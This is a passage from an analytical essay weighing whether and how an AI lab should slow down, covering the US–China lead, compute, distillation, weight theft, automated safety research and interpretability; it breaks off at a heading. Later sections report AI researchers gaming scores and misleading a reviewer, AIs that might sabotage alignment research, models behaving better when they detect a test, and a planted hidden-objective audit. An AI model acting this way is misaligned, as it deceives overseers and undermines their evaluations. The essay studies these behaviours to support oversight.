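*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, but warns that it may not stay stable. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, a rival could stop them only by threatening a missile strike. This is awkward for anyone who also wants labs to protect themselves against state spies, as Amodei does, because security that keeps Chinese agents out also removes ways for China to stop an American project without bombing it.

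It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. AI research becomes automated gradually, with no event as unmistakable as a missile launch. Hendrycks and colleagues draw the line at fully autonomous research, but a rival would have to judge from outside when a lab had crossed it. They class defining such thresholds as a "wicked" problem, one with no fixed solution. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites an article by David Abecassis of MIRI on the changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

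Even an unreliable threat of sabotage matters to a lab that wants the largest possible lead. Up to a point, a longer lead gives the lab more time for safety work, but a lead that is too long may persuade a rival to attempt sabotage rather than wait.

### What a halt would cost, and who would enforce it

An agreed halt would delay any benefits superintelligence might bring. Grace mentions that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She uses the case to show that societies often hold back valuable technologies, but it also shows how much harm such delays can do.

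People could keep most of what AI can already do during a halt. Katzke and Futerman would limit their treaty to frontier general-purpose systems, because they think one covering all AI would fail. Hospitals and laboratories could go on using existing models and building specialised ones. People would miss out on the extra benefit of superintelligence for as long as the halt lasted, so MIRI's indefinite halt would give up much more than a pause of a year or two, and is harder to justify to anyone who thinks the danger is moderate.

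How much danger the benefits could justify is a separate matter. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Calculations put the real risk lower, and the test went ahead. Hubinger's 10% is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. AI could bring far greater benefits than the bomb, which might justify a higher limit, but no government has asked its public to accept one. (Critics also warn that chips and methods would accumulate during a halt, creating an overhang that allowed a sudden jump afterwards.)

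Enforcing a halt could start a war. In a 2023 article that Katzke and Futerman quote, Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Katzke and Futerman doubt that airstrikes would be needed. They argue that if political leaders understood how dangerous a race was, none would have reason to cheat, and fear of conflict might be enough to enforce the agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to break any treaty that isn't backed by the threat of force.

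If they are right, a halt carries some risk of war. But both papers also predict attacks on data centres if countries race, so the risk of war doesn't come only from a treaty. Under a treaty, governments would at least know beforehand what would provoke an attack, and inspectors could settle false alarms. A treaty would help much less with a country that had never signed it. Attacking that country, which had broken no promise, would be hard to justify unless the danger from AI was nearly as great as Yudkowsky believes. If the country had nuclear weapons, the attack could cause the kind of catastrophe the halt was meant to prevent.

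### Whether Amodei would want a pause that bound everyone

Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get to powerful AI first. thezvi, repeating a request he credits to Scott Alexander, asks Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties, so that this reason no longer applied. thezvi suspects Amodei's answer is no. If so, he thinks Amodei should say that his other reasons, AI's potential benefits and his belief that Anthropic can build it safely, are enough by themselves.

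If Amodei would welcome a pause that bound everyone, he shares PauseAI's goal and doubts only that others would comply, so better inspection could change his mind. If he wouldn't welcome even that pause, no promise from Beijing would be enough to make him stop, and China is not his main reason for carrying on.

Amodei's record suggests that he would support a shorter pause. A full pause is the most ambitious level of his plan for talks with authoritarian governments. Anthropic has also proposed a mechanism for leading labs to slow or pause frontier training together, which Fudan University describes as a way to secure a buffer period. Amodei could consistently want everyone to stop for the extra year or two he hopes to gain while opposing an indefinite halt.

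## How large the lead is and what slowing would cost

A developer that slows down without an agreement uses up some of its lead. Most estimates put the American lead over China at three to twelve months. Part of that spread is uncertainty, but much of it comes from people measuring different things.

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses its Capabilities Index to measure the American lead over China. For each day, it calculates how long ago the best American model was at the level of the best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. Since 2023, the gap has averaged seven months. It was 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and has been as short as four months. By December 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI released that April.

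This method measures a backward-looking gap. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes it from the forward-looking gap, which is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. A lab deciding whether to slow down needs the forward-looking gap. The two are equal only if the follower makes the same progress as fast as the leader did. If Chinese labs moved at half that speed, a backward-looking gap of seven months would mean a forward-looking gap of 14 months. Nearly everyone quotes the backward-looking gap because the forward-looking one is a forecast.

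The most alarming figure is the 2.7% difference in performance between the best American and Chinese models in Stanford University's annual survey of the field, which Rogelberg (2026) reports in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*. It comes from Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 there and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, scored 1,464 (The Next Web, 2026).

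The percentage means very little, because Arena's scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing any of the leaderboard's predictions. Only the 39-point difference matters, and under the standard formula for such ratings, it means that people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Models that are nearly tied in votes can still differ a lot on hard problems. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions that voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini, a much smaller model, by about the same margin, although the mini models did quite a bit worse on some other tests.

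Government testers have found Chinese models several months behind the frontier. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a UK AI Security Institute study in which leading Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, claims that its Kimi K3 model is comparable to the best American ones. But a joint American and British assessment put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

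The choice of statistical test can change the estimated lag by months. *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats an older closed model in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the scores, which gives an average lag of four months. Using the open model's best-estimate score instead would give an average lag of six months.

The measured lead also depends on who released a model last. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026, shortly after its release, and ninth by mid-September, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). It fell because four American companies had released new models. Between the two rankings, David Sacks argued that such Chinese advances showed the United States must not slow AI down with excessive regulation. The gap will look short just after a Chinese release and might look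 twice as long a few weeks later.

Amodei's range of 6 to 12 months is a judgement rather than a measurement. It may be higher than the other estimates because he knows what his company hasn't released.

### What the published figures leave out

Epoch dates each model by its public release. ChinaTalk argues that this understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. It adds two months, which would raise Epoch's average lead to nine months. The two months are a personal estimate, but the direction of the error is hard to dispute. During the roughly four months that Anthropic withheld Mythos, the public record showed a narrower gap than the real one.

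The same bias could make a sensible policy look like a failure. If American labs held back every model for six months longer than they do now, and Chinese labs carried on as before, Epoch's gap would fall from seven months to one. What either side could build would not have changed, but a government that had adopted the delay for safety reasons would come under pressure to drop it.

All these figures also compare the best American model, whoever made it, with the best Chinese one. If a careful lab slows down alone and another American company is a month behind it, the national lead shrinks by a month at most. The careful lab may lose customers and influence, and a less careful company may replace it as the leader, but China gains very little. Fear of China is therefore a much better argument against slowing the whole American industry than against one company slowing down.

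### What compute is worth in months

IFP estimates the lead from chips instead of test scores. As ChinaTalk reports it, the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage alone should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. IFP thinks the Chinese labs make up about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch observes.

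A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months (13/4). 80,000 Hours compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The comparison fits, since four times as many chips is two doublings, or 6.5 months.

On this calibration, cutting American compute to a fraction x of its present level shortens the lead from chips by 3.25 × log₂(1/x) months, so halving compute shortens it by about 3.3 months. How much of the actual lead would remain depends on how much Chinese labs still gain by drafting, that is, by copying the leader. They might keep winning back half of whatever lead the chips provide, because a slower leader gives them less to copy. Or they might keep winning back the full 6.5 months until they drew level and had nothing left to copy.

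| American compute kept | Ratio to China | Lead from compute alone | Lead if drafting wins back half | Lead if drafting wins back 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | 13.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Three-quarters | 12 | 11.7 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Half | 8 | 9.8 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| A quarter | 4 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 0 |
| An eighth | 2 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0 |

The United States could give up a quarter of its compute and lose little more than a month of its lead, but deeper cuts become dangerous. Parrack suggests that the United States keep only twice as much research compute as China. That corresponds roughly to the bottom row of the table, where the lead is three months at best and may have disappeared.

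Ordinary safety rules would slow a lab very little. Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten that the laws under discussion in 2025 would add 1% to the cost of training a model, and that the next round might add another 1%. Losing 2% of compute would set a lab back about three days.

These numbers depend on four assumptions, each open to question. One is the ratio of 16. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of about 5.3. By the same conversion, that ratio is worth 7.8 months, which would explain nearly all of the observed gap and mean that distillation had done almost nothing to narrow it. The Federal Reserve counted whole countries, while IFP counted the leading labs, which is the better comparison for this purpose. Even so, the estimated value of distillation depends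 heavily on which chips one counts.

The conversion from compute to months is just as uncertain. Alexander thinks a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years, which means that halving a lab's compute would set it back 3.6 to 7.2 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* implies a shorter delay. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every 2 to 2.9 months as methods improve, so a lab with half its rival's compute could match that rival 2 to 2.9 months later.

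The calculation also treats the loss as happening once, but it would probably grow over time because, according to Epoch, labs spend most of their compute on experiments. The loss would grow little under a two-month limit, but under one lasting years it could become much larger than the table suggests.

Finally, the table holds China's supply of chips fixed, although that supply depends most on American policy. Alexander quotes IFP's projections of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at the usual rate, and about 1.7 times as much with free sales of advanced chips. If those ratios lasted, they would translate into leads of 16 months, 11 months and two and a half months. Opening the chip trade would therefore shorten the lead about as much as halving American compute four times.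 Given that, it is odd that Sacks supported looser chip controls while also saying that every month counts.

### Limiting inputs and delaying releases

Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on automated research takes away part of the lab's progress every month it lasts. If AI systems make research s times as fast, a lab that stops using them loses 1 − 1/s of its progress. When s is 1.5, the lab loses a third, and a rival that kept up the lab's earlier pace would need 21 months to close a seven-month gap. When s is 3, the rival would need ten and a half months. In April 2026, Epoch judged the speed-up to be noticeable at most, and expected it to become much larger within a few years. The limit therefore slows the lab least early on, when it also prevents the least.

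ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose a significant part of its lead, but probably not all of it, if it restricted compute or automated research. Labs could offset some of that loss by also delaying releases, which would leave Chinese labs less to learn from. ChinaTalk therefore concludes that the United States could regulate its own labs without first reaching an agreement with China.

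IFP's figures imply that a release delay of about six months would deprive Chinese labs of nearly all the benefit they get from drafting, and that a longer delay would add little.

A release delay also costs the lab money. ChinaTalk expects American labs to lose revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese competitors, and labs pay for chips out of revenue and investment. By IFP's calibration, a lab that had to buy a tenth less compute would fall about two weeks behind. That would matter little to the country, but an American rival could take advantage of it.

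### How much China depends on American models

The case for delaying releases assumes that Chinese labs learn a great deal from American ones. If they don't, delaying releases gains nothing, and slowing down in any other way shortens the American lead by the full time lost. tilmanr and Schaeffer therefore argue, in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (2026), that the important question is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They distinguish what Chinese labs could do with their own chips, talent and data from what those labs get from the United States.

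Distillation means training a model on a finished model's answers. It lets a follower skip much of reinforcement learning, an expensive stage of training in which a model attempts hard problems and learns from what worked. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* explains that American companies now spend more than half of their compute on this stage, up from a twentieth in early 2024. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

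Chinese companies appear to be using distillation on a very large scale. Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation campaigns. They called distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, in a passage quoted by PJ Media's *China's $5.6 Million AI Miracle Just Got a Lot Less Miraculous* (2026). China denies the accusation. Anthropic and the agencies both want tighter controls. The number of messages also doesn't show how much a company learned from them.

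Several researchers doubt that distillation, or training on a frontier model's outputs, has helped Chinese labs very much. beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that it gives a new model a good start at reasoning, but strongly disagrees that Chinese progress would slow substantially without it. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds the benefit of the distillation campaigns Anthropic described "very mixed", partly because much of what people call distillation is routine data cleaning, which many models can do. Chan, in written testimony to Congress, agreed that the campaigns were serious but said they didn't fully explain how Chinese labs had built world-class models.

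Epoch takes a position in between, guessing that distillation can cut the compute a lab needs severalfold, but not enough to close the tenfold gap between many Chinese labs and the frontier. The data are easy to get. About 4 billion tokens (pieces of text) are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But smaller models retain less of what they copy. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, while distilled models scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. Labs that distil also still have to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning.

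A saving of several times the compute is consistent with IFP's figure of four, but both estimates rely on the same experiments with R1, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Chinese labs could also keep up by being more efficient, but Epoch sees little reason to expect labs with fewer chips to innovate faster. DeepSeek has invented important ways to save compute, and a shortage of chips encourages that kind of research. But a lab needs compute to test new ideas, and American labs have far more of it. They also pay junior researchers about twice as much as Chinese labs do, even after adjusting for prices, and they can adopt whatever Chinese labs publish.

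Drafting includes more than distillation. ChinaTalk points out that frontier labs pay a premium for the newest datasets and training exercises, which suppliers later sell more widely and far more cheaply. A follower that waits a few months can buy much of the same training at the lower price. ChinaTalk therefore estimates that drafting is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months.

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect distillation as it happens. Anthropic says these measures have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in less than 1%. If Chinese progress depends on distillation as much as IFP believes, the gap should widen over the next few rounds of releases.

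There are early signs of this. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could grow to nine months. On one widely used index, the best American model scores 65 and the best Chinese one 47, although the index recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse. But Washington tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed its releases because it can't get enough chips, so a wider gap wouldn't show which measure had caused it.

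The defences can also be bypassed. Grey-market "transfer stations" in China resell access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some also sell their users' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models learned a great deal from these reconstructions.

Coding is the hardest skill to protect from copying. When Claude edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer can see every step, so hiding the model's reasoning doesn't hide how it does the work. A follower can also check copied code by running it. MiniMax's campaign focused on this kind of work and accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February. Coding is also the skill that lets AI systems automate AI research, so Chinese labs may be closest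 in the area where a careful American lab would most want room to slow down.

This evidence makes it hard to defend a drafting fraction of zero or one in the earlier formula. Over a long slowdown, the United States would probably regain some of the lead it gave up, perhaps half if IFP is right.

### What happens to a lead if someone steals the model

Distillation takes months and produces an imperfect copy, whereas someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself as soon as the files are copied. The thief doesn't need to do the research behind the model or have the compute used to train it.

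Theft of the leader's model does the most damage during a slowdown. The leader would still have more chips after a theft, and a thief with a sixteenth of the compute could run only about a sixteenth as many copies of the model, whether to serve customers or to do research. If the leader were still moving at full speed, it would start to pull ahead again. But if it had stopped to make the model safe, the thief could continue from the same point without stopping.

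Delaying a model's release increases the risk of theft. A follower that can't buy access to the model has more reason to steal it, and thieves have more time to do so while it stays inside the lab. Limits on internal use have the same effect.

Even a modest monthly risk of theft adds up. If thieves had a 5% chance of success each month (an invented figure), a nine-month lead would have only a 63% chance of lasting in full. Few other uses of a month would protect the lead as well as improving security. If the lab spent the first month on security and halved the risk for the other eight, the chance would rise to 78%.

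Some safety regulation directly helps protect the lead. Alexander notes that California's SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect unreleased weights, and that the security that keeps spies out of data centres also keeps hostile AIs from escaping. He argues that it is therefore too early to say whether safety rules slow the United States down relative to China. The rules cause delays of days, and preventing one theft could save months. But a duty to report security practices doesn't guarantee good ones, and employees can still leak secrets about training methods from memory.

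### Whether being first decides anything

Some people think a seven-month lead could change the balance of power, because they expect AI to take over AI research. Seven months of AI progress doesn't usually do that, but if automation made progress ten times as fast, the leader would make nearly six years' worth of progress, at today's speed, in that time. A follower that reached the same point seven months later would be nearly six years behind by present standards.

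Chips could make the advantage last. Epoch points out that the companies with the most compute can run the most copies of the best models, and so speed up their own research more than their rivals can. The gap in capabilities could then widen even if the gap in chips stayed the same. The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument in *Why America Wins*, but only for an intelligence explosion that comes soon. The group agrees that China will be in a strong position if the explosion comes in the 2030s, when the country may have solved its chip problem.

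Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises Phil Trammell's suggestion that even millions of virtual researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work, coordinating it and combining the results. If he is right, a leader with many more virtual researchers wouldn't make proportionally more progress, and a follower with fewer might stay close.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly even when it improves fast. Factory owners had electric motors long before they gained much from them, since they first had to redesign their factories. On this view, a country whose best model is seven months behind has lost very little. Bauschard similarly questions how a slightly better model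 would produce military dominance.

Chinese strategy seems to assume something similar. Alexander describes a plan to accept models one or two years behind America's for about a decade while putting them to work faster in factories, robots and weapons. He thinks the plan is sensible unless superintelligence arrives first, in which case the extra robots and drones won't matter much. Some Chinese executives also see a drawback. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he told staff that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make overtaking it difficult.

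The evidence so far supports the sceptics. Chinese equivalents have tended to appear four to six months after each new American model, and no company's lead has yet become self-reinforcing. But people did most of the research in that period, so we can't be certain from it what will happen when AI does most of the work.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI spreads slowly, a few months of delay at the frontier does little harm. It also does less for safety, because people have more time to find and fix AI's problems as they adopt it. A lab that holds this view has little reason to race or to pause, and its government should worry more about how quickly schools, hospitals and factories learn to use AI well.

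Someone who expects a decisive advantage has more reason to protect the lead, but less reason than it seems to keep all of it. A country that used up six months of a seven-month lead before research sped up tenfold would still enter that period a month ahead, and that month would equal ten months of research at the earlier pace. But nobody can measure the lead to within a month. With estimates that range from three months to twelve, a leader planning to keep only one month might already have lost it. On this view, it is sensible to slow down in ways that give up the least lead, such as delaying releases and securing weights, and to save larger slowdowns for when better measurements or tighter chip controls have widened the margin.

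## What extra time buys, and whether interpretability can tell a lab when to deploy

A lab that gives up part of its lead has to get something in return. In the worked example, each month of delay removed about 15% of the remaining risk, but that rate was invented. If the real rate is close to zero, a careful lab that waits only lets its rivals catch up.

Amodei wants the extra time for operational excellence, alignment, interpretability and more testing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Operational excellence means running a lab without avoidable mistakes. In a passage quoted by Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei blames incidents at Anthropic partly on broken training environments that the company had failed to filter out. Fixing such mistakes takes people and time but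 no scientific breakthrough, so even a few weeks could help. Alignment and interpretability are open research problems, and people disagree about how much a year's work on them would achieve.

### Whether to delay early or late

Amodei dismisses a 2023 pause because researchers could have learned too little from the models of the time, but some preparation doesn't depend on having advanced models to study. *We're not ready*, an older forum post, warns that good enough information security could take years to build. Nobody can predict when the breakthroughs that alignment needs will come, so even decades might not be enough. Laws, treaties and inspection methods also take years, however good the models are. Anyone who thinks this kind of preparation is the bottleneck should want to slow down as early as possible.

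Amodei's history of interpretability in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* also suggests that extra time early on had some value. Researchers first found neurons that detected cars and wheels in the image models of 2014 to 2020, then moved to language models and eventually identified more than 30 million concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet. They learned a lot from these models, even though the models were weak by present standards. An extra year in 2023 would probably have advanced interpretability, but researchers could not have used it to learn how a swarm of capable agents goes wrong.

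The case for saving extra time for later is that developers have to make each new generation of AI safe before they build it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, warns that a developer without enough time at any stage will fail. Research done earlier helps only if its results still apply to the new systems. A month of later research may also achieve more, because AI can do some of the work.

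A lab that saves its time for later has to recognise when to use it, though, and the stages are getting shorter. METR estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Halving that speed now would only return Anthropic to its 2025 pace.

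People also disagree about how much time is enough. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland writes that his group, the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, even if AI speeds up safety research. The group therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate with China.

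Both estimates could be right, because they refer to different levels of risk. At the rate in the worked example, 12 months of delay would cut a 50% risk to about 7%, but reaching 0.1% would take just over three years, or more than six if safety research moved at half that rate. The first year removes most of the risk, but a government that insists on near-certainty needs far more time than any lead provides.

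### Overhang

Chip factories would keep running during a halt. If the compute available for training grew 4.5-fold a year, roughly the rate Epoch AI has estimated, a lab could train its next model after a two-year halt with about 20 times as much compute as its last. The lab would skip several generations of models that people could have studied, and studying them is Amodei's main reason for slowing down.

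This objection is strongest against an early halt. If developers catch up completely as soon as the halt ends, a dangerous model arrives when it would have anyway, unless that date falls within the halt. In that case, a six-month halt in 2023 would not have delayed the models of 2026, but a halt that began just before a dangerous model was due would delay it by nearly the full length of the halt.

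However, labs are unlikely to catch up completely after a halt. They buy chips with revenue and investment, which would shrink if they couldn't build better models. They also need large experiments to find out which new methods work. Governments could also restrict chip production during the halt, or let labs resume in steps. If each new model could use at most twice the compute of the one before, a lab would need five models to reach 20 times the pre-halt level, and people could study each one before the next was built.

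Progress in methods is harder to stop. Lifland estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which suggests that a lab loses little if its research continues. Better methods would also weaken a lasting freeze on training compute. If they cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, as Epoch has estimated, five years of progress would take nearly twelve years under the freeze. But if the compute needed halves every 2 to 2.9 months, as MIRI estimated, the same progress would take only about seven years.

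### Automated safety research

AI could make each month of delay more useful by doing some of the safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Two of the three authors were affiliated with Anthropic.

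For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to retrain a small open-weight model. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. A monitor, also built from Opus 4.8, checked the code. The copy then trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, and a separate program scored the retrained model. The copies shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

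The scoring made it hard to succeed by cheating. On each test, the program scored a new method by the fraction of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. It combined these fractions with a geometric mean, so a zero on one test made the overall score zero. It rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. One more test stayed hidden from the AI researchers throughout.

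The best method also improved results on the hidden test for all ten problems. The methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced bad behaviour in almost all of the longer simulated conversations but did not eliminate it. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience, to propose methods for seven of the ten problems. Each researcher had up to eight hours. On all seven problems, the AI system found a method that beat the best human idea, after about six and a half hours on average. The comparison is unfair to the humans, who had one attempt and couldn't revise it, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But making that many attempts is much of what automation offers. At about $4 an hour for each copy, five copies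 running for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received only some of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 produced a version that scored 65% on a broad behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. If a weaker model can do this much for a stronger one, a lab could use models it already trusts to help align more capable ones.

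The AI researchers broke the rules in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, they tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but they note that their AI researchers weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

The largest limitation is that the AI researchers needed a measurable score to optimize. A lab worries most about problems it can't yet measure, and Chen and colleagues don't claim to have automated work on those. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and a two-day experiment takes as long as 96 half-hour training runs done one after another. Slow experiments are a good reason to want more months, because a lab can't speed them up much by adding researchers.

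Relying on automation could also give a lab false confidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways in which it could fail. The AIs doing the research might sabotage it, the lab might fail to find a solution and know that it had failed, or the research might contain serious unintentional errors that neither people nor AI noticed. Only in the second case would the lab know to keep waiting. In the other two, it would believe the risk had fallen, stop waiting, and deploy a system as dangerous as before.

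AI may also speed up capabilities research more than safety research. Chen and colleagues worry about this because capabilities research usually gets quicker feedback. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, mentions that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks, though one model's weakness is little evidence about the next model. If automation speeds up both kinds of research but capabilities more, a lab needs to slow its capabilities work just to stop the gap between capabilities and safety from widening. If the lab can instead pause capabilities work and use its AI researchers for safety, automation makes each month of delay more productive.

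### How researchers look inside a model

After months of safety work, a lab still has to decide whether its model is fit to deploy. It can test the model's behaviour, but a deceptive model would also behave well in tests. Amodei compares such testing to asking people whether they are terrorists. Interpretability might provide evidence that is harder to fake.

A language model turns each piece of text it reads into a long list of numbers, called activations, and changes the list many times before choosing the next word. Researchers can record these numbers, but a single number rarely corresponds to a single concept. Models represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts, an arrangement called superposition.

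A probe tests for one concept that researchers choose in advance. To build a probe for deception, they collect activations from cases where the model is lying and cases where it is honest. They then find the weights w that best separate the two groups, so that the score w·x for a new list of activations x is high when the model is lying. Probes take little enough compute to run on everything a model does. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert" to them because they are simple and they work.

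A high score shows that the activations resemble those in the examples of lying, but not that the model is using the information or intends to deceive anyone. A low score is even weaker evidence, because a model might deceive people in a way that looks nothing like the examples.

Researchers can find learned features without knowing in advance what they are looking for. A program called a sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, d₁, d₂ and so on, and approximates each list of activations, x, as a sum, f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, in which nearly all the f's are zero. Many of the directions match concepts people can recognise, such as hesitation or music that expresses discontent. Another AI system labels the directions, because there are too many for people to read.

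This can find a concept nobody thought to test for, but it misses many others. Amodei estimated that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so the 30 million found in Claude 3 Sonnet might be about 3% of the total. A model's most dangerous concept could be among those the dictionary left out. The labels can also be wrong, and the sum only approximates the original activations.

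Researchers use steering to find out whether a concept affects what a model does. They add a multiple of the concept's direction to the model's activations, or subtract it, and watch how the behaviour changes. When Anthropic strengthened the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This shows cause and effect, which a probe can't. But strong steering can put a model into a state it would never reach by itself, so bad behaviour under steering doesn't prove the model would behave badly in normal use.

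Researchers can also trace a circuit, a group of features that act on one another in sequence. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude activates a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. A circuit like this for a dangerous decision would be very strong evidence, because it would show how the model reached that decision. But in 2025, Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits by hand and expected a model to contain millions.

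### Whether the model knows it is being tested

A model that can recognise a test may behave well only because it is being tested. Amodei warned in January 2026 that a problem could arise in training but not show up in testing, because models behave differently in different circumstances.

Researchers can use steering to check whether a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. They find the direction that separates its activations in obvious tests from those in ordinary use, subtract it, and rerun the safety tests. If the model behaves just as well when it no longer seems to detect the test, the original results are more believable.

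Anthropic did this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. When researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, it misbehaved somewhat more often on some tests, so part of its good behaviour had depended on recognising the test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses this work as an example of simple steering working better than more complex methods.

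Anthropic's researchers now also watch for training that makes a model more aware of being evaluated. When Chen and colleagues used Sonnet 5 to align the early version of Opus 4.8, they rejected any method that had this effect. Without that rule, Sonnet 5 could have raised its score by teaching the model to spot audits.

For the same reason, a lab should be careful about training a model against its own internal tests. If researchers keep adjusting the model until a deception probe stops reacting, they may have removed the deception or taught the model to represent it in a form the probe can't detect. A test kept out of training remains more trustworthy, as Chen and colleagues' hidden test did.

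### Searching for a planted flaw

It is hard to know how well these methods work on real deception, because nobody knows which models are deceptive. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic got around this by training a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asking four teams that knew nothing about the objective to find out what was wrong with the model.

The three teams that succeeded could examine the model's internals and training data, while the team that failed could only talk to the model. This is a good argument for giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, since a regulator who could only talk to a model might miss what an evaluator inside the lab would find.

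The exercise is weaker evidence for interpretability in particular. Amodei writes that some of the successful teams made productive use of interpretability tools, but the teams also had other methods, such as prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer and letting it continue. A reader of *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, an essay by Nanda, worries that such tricks worked because nobody had put much effort into making the exercise's model look harmless. AI companies train their products heavily to appear friendly, which might also hide a bad objective from anyone who only reads the model's answers. If so, evidence from inside the model could be more useful for real models than it was in the exercise.

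The teams also knew that something was wrong with the model, which a lab about to deploy wouldn't know. The lab would need to know how often its methods raise false alarms about sound models. An exercise with one flawed model can't establish that, or how often the methods catch flaws. To be 95% confident that a method catches at least 80% of flaws, a lab would have to find 14 different planted flaws without missing one.

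### What to do with the result

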